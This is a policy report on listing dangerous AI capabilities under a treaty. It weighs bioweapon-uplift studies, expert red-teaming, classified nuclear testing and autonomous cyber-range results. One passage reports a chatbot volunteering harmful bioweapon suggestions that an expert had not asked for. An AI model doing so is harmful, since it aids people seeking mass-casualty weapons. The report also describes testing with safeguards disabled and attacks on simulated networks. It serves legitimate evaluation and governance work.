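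### Who can start a listing

Most of these drafts pay little attention to who may propose a change. Existing regimes differ considerably.

| Regime | Who can start the process | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | The Director-General must evaluate the proposal and the Executive Council must make a recommendation |
| Stockholm Convention | Any member state | The review committee must screen a complete file |
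| 1971 drug convention | Any member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO assesses the drug, then the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes or postpones |
| EU rules on systemic risk | The European Commission; its scientific panel can raise an alert | The Commission may leave an alert unanswered |
| MIRI draft | The technical body; for restricted research, also members, researchers and organisations by request | The United States and China can each veto a change |

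Leaving proposals to states is simple, and it makes sense because states would have to carry out the resulting duties. But states may stay silent, as they did over the Novichoks after the Salisbury poisoning. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so those two governments would often see the evidence first and have the most to lose from a listing. Other members could file a proposal, but few of them could test the models.

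The MIRI draft gives the same two governments a veto because no agreement could work without them. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both to agree protects the limits from pressure to relax them. The veto also makes the limits harder to tighten. If the head of the technical body lowered the computing limit in an emergency, the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Other members could only recommend amendments, which the two governments could ignore.

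States may also propose listings to hold back a rival. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a government that was behind could propose listing whatever only the leader's models could do. Describing capabilities in entries, and never naming a model or company, would limit the damage, because each entry would also bind the proposer's own developers once they caught up. The committee could also require test results for the proposer's own leading models. A selfish motive should not be enough to reject a proposal, since a rival may be the only party willing to point out a real danger.

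A scientific panel with its own right to propose listings would be the best protection against no one proposing them. WHO has this right for drugs, but it also assesses the drugs it proposes. An AI treaty should assign proposal and assessment to different bodies, because experts who have argued for a listing are poor judges of the case. The panel would need a right to obtain evidence from developers, and a majority rule like the EU panel's would stop a few members from filing proposals on their own. If governments chose all its members, the states that host the developers could still keep the panel from proposing listings.

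National AI institutes already have staff who test the models, which a panel would lack. But the institutes belong to governments, and a minister could stop one from filing against a national company. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research suggesting that institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own country. The treaty could let two institutes from different countries file jointly. It could also require every institute to send the panel its results on listed or proposed capabilities, so that the panel could act on a result that a government preferred to ignore.

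Developers usually learn of a new capability before anyone else, but they have little reason to propose restrictions on their own products. They might propose an entry if they already met its requirements and smaller competitors could not afford to. They should be required to report new capabilities and allowed to request that entries be removed, but not allowed to propose entries. Their employees need a separate channel. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel contract terms that forbid them to speak, and offer them asylum.

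Outsiders sometimes find abilities that developers have missed, for example by prompting a model in a new way. The MIRI draft lets researchers and organisations ask for changes to the list of restricted research, and an AI schedule could accept petitions in the same way. But a committee that accepted petitions from anyone could be swamped with hundreds a year, and language models make long, plausible ones easy to write.

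Petitions should therefore go to the scientific panel, which could adopt a good one as its own proposal. Each petition would have to include a test that the panel could repeat, and the panel would have to reply with reasons by a deadline. A rejected petitioner could petition again only with new evidence. A yearly quota on petitions, similar to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, would be simpler, but a government or company that feared a listing could use it up early in the year with weak petitions.

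## Help with biological weapons as a candidate for listing

A state that proposed "substantial help in making a biological weapon" as the first entry on an AI schedule could already submit plenty of evidence. Companies and researchers have tested AI systems for this ability with exam questions, expert probing, written plans and one large laboratory trial. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves but has no inspectors and no rules on AI, so a schedule entry would add duties that apply to the AI systems.

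### Who gets the help, and compared with what

The proposer would first have to say whom the system helps and with what kind of weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds that could serve as a first draft. Anthropic defined them in its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5:

- A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
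- A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

A trial with beginners can support a finding on CB-1 but provides almost no evidence about CB-2. Neither definition quantifies the help or specifies what people would use without the model. A treaty entry could define substantial help as a stated improvement over what similar people achieve with the internet alone.

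### Knowledge tests

The weakest evidence comes from exams. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test with researchers from several other institutions. The test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

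An exam is easy to repeat on each new model, and a government without a laboratory can understand the score. But the score only measures how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, and a person with the right answer may still fail in the laboratory. Companies used to cite low scores to help rule out danger, but they no longer can, because models now beat most experts on most of these tests, as METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, pointed out.

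*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than beginners with only the internet. The 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect. However, the study measured uplift only in solving problems on a computer, and a fourfold gain in accuracy does not mean that someone is four times as likely to produce a weapon.

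The models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. On the virology exam, assisted beginners scored 28%, about half what the best models scored alone. So the measured uplift depended partly on how well people used the models, and it could grow even if the models didn't change.

### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous answers out of a model and assess them. In April 2026, several biosecurity experts who advise AI companies described alarming results to the New York Times. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot volunteered harmful suggestions he had not thought to ask for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

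The companies' reply is incomplete. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information put together on request differs starkly from trying, probably without success, to find the pieces. But red-teaming cannot measure that difference, because no second group attempts the same task without the model. Relman's account establishes that a chatbot produced certain text. His judgment of whether the text would have helped anyone is a professional opinion, and other professionals disagree. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist also at Stanford, thinks that today's chatbots have had a fairly limited net effect on the risk, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek report on that newspaper's coverage.

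A committee would still want expert testimony, since no ethical study can have people build a real weapon. That testimony would be stronger evidence if the experts scored the answers against a written scale before learning which model produced them, and if someone other than the developer paid the experts. The committee would also have to read the transcripts in private.

### Planning studies

In a planning study, people write a plan for obtaining or making a weapon, and graders score it. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write one. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the results, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group makes such a study better evidence than red-teaming, but nobody carries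 out the plans, so the graders have to guess whether they would work.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in exercises with highly trained people. In one, five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, developed attack scenarios on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but a critical review found serious gaps in every plan. In a chemical version, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet.

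The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise with a harmless aim. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with someone skilled at using language models and given 16 hours to design a defence against an imagined crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. This suggests that specialist knowledge mattered less once everybody had the model, which is close to what CB-2 describes. Graders also estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But there were only six pairs, and none did the work without AI to test that estimate.

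### The laboratory trial

Trials in a physical laboratory are the best evidence available, because participants have to do the lab work themselves. An early pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with beginners using the internet alone, but it was too small to produce a statistically significant result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported a far larger trial, run by Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

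The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants tried, without instruction, to complete five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

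Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. The numbers alone therefore don't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

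The rest of the data lean toward the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. After seeing how few people had finished the core sequence, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. By that estimate, a beginner with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

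The data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The trial therefore neither proves nor rules out uplift, but it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

A committee's decision on this evidence would depend on its standard of proof and the wording of the entry. The researchers put the probability of some positive effect at 85.5%. If the entry covered any help, and the committee only had to find it more likely than not, the trial would be enough. But the entry is worded as "substantial" help. If that meant raising the chance of success by at least half, the trial would weigh against a listing, because its central estimate is lower than that. The meaning of "substantial" would matter more than any dispute about the statistics, so the proposer would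 need to define it numerically before the committee saw the data.

### Why the result was old when it appeared

The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Four new leading models were released during the trial, according to a METR post by a senior author of the trial, who is therefore not an outside judge of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

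In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at one of the core tasks, in which people had to choose the right materials and method before starting work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work. Twelve succeeded. If only those 29 had a real chance, up to 41% of them managed the hands-on part, rather than the 21% the original count implied.

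Many of the failures therefore came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, also noticed that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers, according to Hindustan Times. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the trial's results, that beginners lack skills no chatbot can teach. Still, participants who picked the wrong materials might also have been less skilled at lab work. No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, so the larger uplift that Rodriguez and colleagues expect is a prediction.

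### Who ran the tests and who checked them

The table goes from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Who ran it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology exam | SecureBio and research partners | Zhang and colleagues reused it, with SecureBio staff on the team |
| Red-teaming reported in April 2026 | Experts who advise AI companies | Other researchers confirmed some of the answers |
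| Planning trial, 2025 | Anthropic | Deloitte graded the plans |
| Planning trials for Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Outside specialists graded the results |
| Laboratory trial | Active Site | An independent statistician assigned the groups; SecureBio and RAND later re-examined the records |

Grading a company's test is a weaker check than repeating it, since the company still chooses the task, the participants and the comparison. According to Anthropic, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, took part in red-teaming Claude Opus 4.5. The laboratory trial has the best record, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

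SecureBio had a part in the virology exam, Zhang and colleagues' study and the re-examination of the laboratory trial. It has also taken a position in the debate. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) makes SecureBio's case that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence. Its counts may still be right, and others could check them against the notebooks. But a committee should not treat its work as three independent confirmations, for the same reason that repeated mentions of Novichoks in patents proved little.

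### What the companies decided

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards without waiting for a trial, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out the level of uplift at which its policy required stricter protection, so the company released the model with that protection, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In effect, each company took on the burden of proving that its models did not pose this risk, and could not meet it.

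Anthropic's later decisions are similar. In June 2026 it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed CB-1, and that it would treat the model as if it did. It concluded that the model did not reach CB-2, because the model was weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious errors, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It reached the same two conclusions for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", in its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and for Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September.

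Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 can probably speed up a well-funded team of experts working on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success". The model still falls short of the CB-2 threshold, which requires it to replace the experts, but a schedule entry worded as "substantial help" would probably cover it.

The thresholds can also change. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change its policy at any time. A committee comparing a verdict from June with one from September would have to check that both used the same threshold.

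A precautionary threshold is only weak evidence of danger. Anthropic found that it could not show its model to be safe, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. The decision carries some weight because a company has little reason to announce costly restrictions on its own product without cause, although one that already has the safeguards might like to see rivals forced to buy them. But if the committee treated such decisions as proof, companies would have a reason to stop making them, and a company that tested nothing would have admitted nothing. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for only one of the seven developers it compared.

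A better rule would require the committee to open a review whenever a developer adopts a biological safeguard as a precaution. The developer would have to hand over the test results behind its decision, and the committee could then judge them for itself.

### Rules for accepting a test

How long a test result remains valid should depend on what the test found. If a model gave substantial help in 2025, it can still do so, and its successors probably can too. A finding of no help should lapse when the developer releases a more capable model, because it may not hold for the new model. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's own tests last year showed its older models could not give real help with dangerous biological research, and that the company has since had to tighten its rules for newer ones.

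Laboratory trials can't keep up with model releases. METR's post proposes running one about every six months and using the results to interpret the quicker tests done on each model in between. This is sensible for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. As the post acknowledges, the plan doesn't work for an irreversible release. A treaty would need evidence from a laboratory trial before a developer published a model's weights.

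The file should state which version of the model the testers used, whether its safeguards were off, what tools it had, how much training the participants got and how often the model refused, because these details can change the result. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for RAND and found that refusals and content filters blocked much of the work with the leading closed models. Anyone who read only the scores could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In the Active Site trial the filters were off, but participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. The trial may well have understated what those models could do for practised users.

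Thorough testing of one model can show that the capability exists, which is enough for an entry describing a capability, but it cannot show which other models have it. Anthropic, for example, sells models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that its smaller Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people unable to develop such weapons on their own. Each model would therefore need its own finding before the duties applied to it. Knowledge tests could still be useful here. If a laboratory trial established that one model gave substantial help, the committee could presume the same of any model that scored at least as well on those tests, and let its developer rebut the presumption with a trial.

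The best trial tested beginners, but the people in Anthropic's latest report on biological misuse were scientists. The Indian Express reports that the company blocked several of them this year, and that they had hidden the purpose of their work. In one case, Anthropic found signs that a grant application involving a virus was for a military research body. The company could not always tell weapons work from vaccine research, so these cases are weak evidence of intent. They do suggest that skilled people want this help, which matters if the listing criteria require evidence of risk as well as hazard. Nobody has yet used AI in a large-scale biological attack, so there is no record of harm to use as evidence.

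According to METR's post, trials with experts will probably be much harder to run, because experts are scarce and success is hard to define in research nobody has done before. Money is a smaller obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model to such a trial costs little. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and could afford many such trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million to the lab. A treaty body that relied on the lab's results would therefore need to know who chose the tests and who could block their publication.

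## Nuclear weapons knowledge in AI models: evidence that cannot be published

Outside researchers could count the results of the biology trial again because they had the participants' notebooks, but they could not do the same for a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge. Governments classify how nuclear weapons work, and the law forbids most people who could judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a bomb-maker from explaining their judgment. If the United States proposed listing "substantial help in making a nuclear weapon", nearly all the states would have to vote without seeing the evidence. The states that debated the Novichoks had too little published data, but they could at least send samples to laboratories.

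### What the US government tested with Anthropic

The best-documented case is the red-teaming of Anthropic's models by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment.

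After a year of this, the NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could legally see it. They used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025.

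The NNSA could not share secrets to test the classifier, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency confirmed whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

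These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed account for its entire 3.8% error rate. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, if one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, that 2% would produce about 20 false alarms for every real catch. When Anthropic ran the classifier on some of its traffic, it did find false alarms in conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, cleared those conversations. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know that it was running.

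These numbers all measure the filter, and they would be the same if Claude knew nothing useful about weapons. A review committee would need to know what the NNSA's staff learned about the model itself, such as how good its answers were, how much expert prompting they took and whether a library would have been as useful. Neither side has published this. The decision to build a filter suggests that the NNSA saw some reason for concern, but a precaution is weak evidence of danger, for the same reason as in biology.

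A sceptical state would also ask who did the testing. The NNSA has asked companies for AI for its "critical operations", including classified development, and ExecutiveGov reports that one aim is to streamline nuclear weapons development. The NNSA's findings may be sound, but China or Iran would be unlikely to accept them on its word alone.

The arrangement also depends on relations between one company and one government. By early March 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, which put the NNSA partnership in doubt (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). US intelligence agencies were testing Anthropic's Mythos model by June, so the break was not complete. But a treaty committee that relied on the partnership could still have lost its main source of evidence because of a dispute unrelated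 to nuclear risk.

### Tests of other companies' models

The NNSA leads the US government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *AI*. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, covers national security more broadly. In May 2026 it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements allow testing in classified environments, that companies supply versions with weaker safeguards, and that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations. It is unclear how many concerned nuclear weapons. CAISI also has far less staff and computing power than the companies, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University notes in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (2026).

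Secrecy has since increased. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The National Security Agency has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI has security-cleared researchers who review how the US nuclear laboratories use its models, but they are helping with the laboratories' work, not publishing tests of risk. OpenAI has published scores on nuclear and radiological knowledge tests, for example in the system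 card for its o1 model, but it built those tests from unclassified questions. No company or national AI institute appears to have published findings from a classified test of a model's nuclear knowledge.

Two different accounts of one of the secret tests are already public. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official then said that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A committee member without a clearance could not tell which account was right, and the two would support quite different listings.

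The same month, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models because of a security concern. The company thought the concern did not justify the order, and more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They could argue with the government without seeing its evidence because many of them used comparable tools every day. Far fewer people could dispute a claim about nuclear weapons this way, and most of them would not be free to speak.

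### Whether knowledge is what a bomb-maker lacks

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, had the same problem when it held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. The experts thought it would be hard to discuss weapons usefully without highly classified information, so the workshops turned to theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less.

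That is a serious argument against a nuclear entry, even though it comes from an industry that would prefer not to have one. Better design advice hardly changes the risk from a group that cannot get enriched uranium or plutonium. But the argument applies much more to terrorists than to governments. A state with its own enrichment plant already has a way to get the material, so knowledge could well be what it lacks.

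The workshops also identified abilities that could help a thief or saboteur, including working out a facility's weak points from scattered public documents and deceiving its staff. The experts noted that none of these is specific to nuclear sites, so they probably belong in a treaty entry on attacks against infrastructure.

### How existing treaties handle secret evidence

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules. Under OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state it concerns says so, or if the Director-General thinks that a leak could damage that state or the convention. A policy issued by OPCW (2018) sorts it into three levels according to the damage a leak would do:

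- Restricted, where a leak would be "prejudicial" to the convention, a member state or a company
- Protected, where it may cause "substantial damage"
- Highly Protected, where it would cause "serious damage"

Samples from inspected sites and the laboratory results on them may belong to the highest level.

Staff see only what their jobs require. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a member state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the secretariat must, if necessary, rewrite them in a less sensitive form before sending them to other states. If someone leaks confidential information, the Director-General can discipline them and waive their immunity from prosecution, and a special commission settles disputes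 between a state and the organisation.

These rules protect a chemical company's recipes fairly well, but they would not be enough for bomb designs, because punishing a leaker does not recover the design. An American official who showed the worst transcripts to a listing committee drawn from all members might also violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from helping other states in any way to make nuclear weapons.

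The OPCW's policy has one rule worth copying, which is that a state may not use confidentiality to conceal that it is breaking the convention. The rule does not cover proposals, because a state that proposes a listing is not under inspection. An AI treaty would need a version for proposers. A state could not rely on evidence that it refused to show to any reviewer, and it would have to disclose to the reviewers any results that weakened its case.

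By contrast, Article 9 of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants provides that information on the health and safety of people and the environment "shall not be regarded as confidential", and under Article 8 all members receive the committee's evaluation of a proposal. This openness suits pollutants because a toxicity study helps people avoid a chemical and is of very little use to a poisoner. In an AI treaty, the rule would mainly be useful against companies, which could no longer withhold a bad test score as a trade secret.

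For nuclear weapons, the treaty could apply the Stockholm rule to a test's result but withhold its content. Members would learn how many attempts the testers made, how long they took, whether the safeguards were on and how the model compared with older ones. This is still risky, because announcing that a particular model gives good advice on bombs would show people which one to try. The committee could wait to name the model until its developer had tightened the safeguards, but that would not help if the weights were already public.

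### What laboratories do with a divided sample

When OPCW inspectors need a sample, the inspected state normally takes it while they watch. The inspectors divide it into eight portions. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, one goes to the inspected state, two are for analysis on site and five are kept in case off-site analysis is needed. If it is, the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse the sample, and the report has to describe their methods. A state that suspects a false result can test its own portion.

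The network's 29 laboratories are spread across 24 countries, including rivals such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Each laboratory normally has to take a proficiency test every year, and its last three grades must be three As or two As and a B. Four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case. This makes it harder for a government to pressure its own scientists.

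An AI treaty could designate testing institutes in the same way. For the proficiency test, the secretariat could secretly train a model in a harmless but unusual skill, such as using an invented code. An institute that failed to find the skill would lose its status until it improved. The results would also give members some idea of how much to trust a report that a model lacks a listed ability.

Dividing the sample is much harder with an AI model. A portion of soil has almost no value to a foreign laboratory, but a copy of a model's weights is the company's whole product. If the company instead lets the institutes use the model over the internet, the institutes cannot easily tell whether they are all using the same version.

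### Four ways to show a secret result

| Method | What a sceptical state could verify | What the proposing state could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel that reports only a conclusion | That named experts saw some evidence and how they voted | Tests it did not show them |
| Repeat tests by institutes in rival states | That a government with no reason to help the proposer reached the same result | That the model it supplied differs from the one on sale |
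| Sealed test set | That nobody changed the questions after seeing the scores | That the questions are easy or beside the point |
| Harmless substitute tasks | The whole test, by running it | That success on the substitute says little about weapons |

A **cleared panel** is the simplest option to set up and resembles what the NNSA and Anthropic already do. However, the proposing state decides who gets a clearance. The United States might admit British experts, but it would not show weapons secrets to Chinese or Russian ones, so the states most likely to doubt the result would have no experts on the panel. Many delegates would also remember February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. The panel could reduce the risk of selective evidence by choosing test sessions at random from a complete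 log and publishing the number of dissenters, but it could not detect sessions that the state had left out of the log.

Repeat tests avoid the clearance problem. American and Chinese institutes would each question the model using their own secret knowledge and exchange only their verdicts, so neither would reveal weapons information to the other. Agreement would be persuasive because neither government normally helps the other. It would be less persuasive to Brazil or Indonesia, which might suspect that the nuclear powers had a common interest in keeping such models from everyone else. Disagreement would be harder to resolve than in chemistry, because the institutes could not compare their methods to find out who was wrong.

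The institutes would also need to test the same model. The developer could give the secretariat a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and let foreign testers work on the developer's premises. The chemical inspectors' annex gives preference to on-site analysis for similar reasons. But the testers' questions would reveal what their government knows about weapons, so they would need a computer that the host could not monitor, and the host would need to be sure that they left without a copy of the weights. Both sides would have to accept this equipment before testing could begin.

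A **sealed test set** uses the same kind of fingerprint. The proposing state writes its questions and lodges their fingerprint with the secretariat before testing starts. If it later shows the questions to a few reviewers, they can confirm that these are the originals. Everyone else learns only that the questions did not change, but could still ask for the scores of older models and of physicists without weapons experience. If a model from 2023 scored as well as the one the state wanted to list, the test would not be measuring a new danger.

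**Harmless substitute tasks** are the only method that every member could check in full. The Frontier Model Forum plans tests of this kind, which use no sensitive or classified information. Testers might give a model a long engineering problem from a civilian field and see whether it can plan the work, find its own mistakes and use specialist software. However, members could not check whether these skills carry over to weapons. Only people who know how weapons are made could judge that, and they would again have to give their conclusion without reasons.

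Combining the substitute tasks with repeat tests would probably work best. Two rival nuclear powers would each test the same group of models on the open tasks and on their own secret questions, then report whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other. As with laboratory trials in biology, they would need to do this only occasionally, and any member could test new models on the open tasks in between. If the two governments disagreed, or only the proposer had done the comparison, members could still adopt a duty to report high scores on the open tasks. A ban or a limit on publishing weights should wait until the second government confirms the result, because a mistake would harm states that had no way to check the evidence.

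## Autonomous cyber attack: a dangerous capability with many legitimate uses

Testers can publish far more about an AI system's ability to break into computers than about its knowledge of nuclear weapons. They can build a network, let the system attack it and publish the score. Treaty members would have more trouble deciding how strict an entry on this ability should be. Security teams and software companies use the same skills every day to find and fix security holes in their own systems, and most treaties treat extensive legitimate use as a reason to be lenient.

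An attack is autonomous if the system gets from a starting point to control of a network without a person directing the steps.

### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Taking over one of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over the ten attempts, and the next best model averaged 16.

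A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the April version could not complete.

Both networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

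| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
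| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wants readers to treat the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, since bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide might have improved the scores. But the results do not establish a minimum level of danger to a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error put the models further inside it than the researchers intended.

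Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Many such networks are probably less secure than the simulated one.

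### What ten runs can prove

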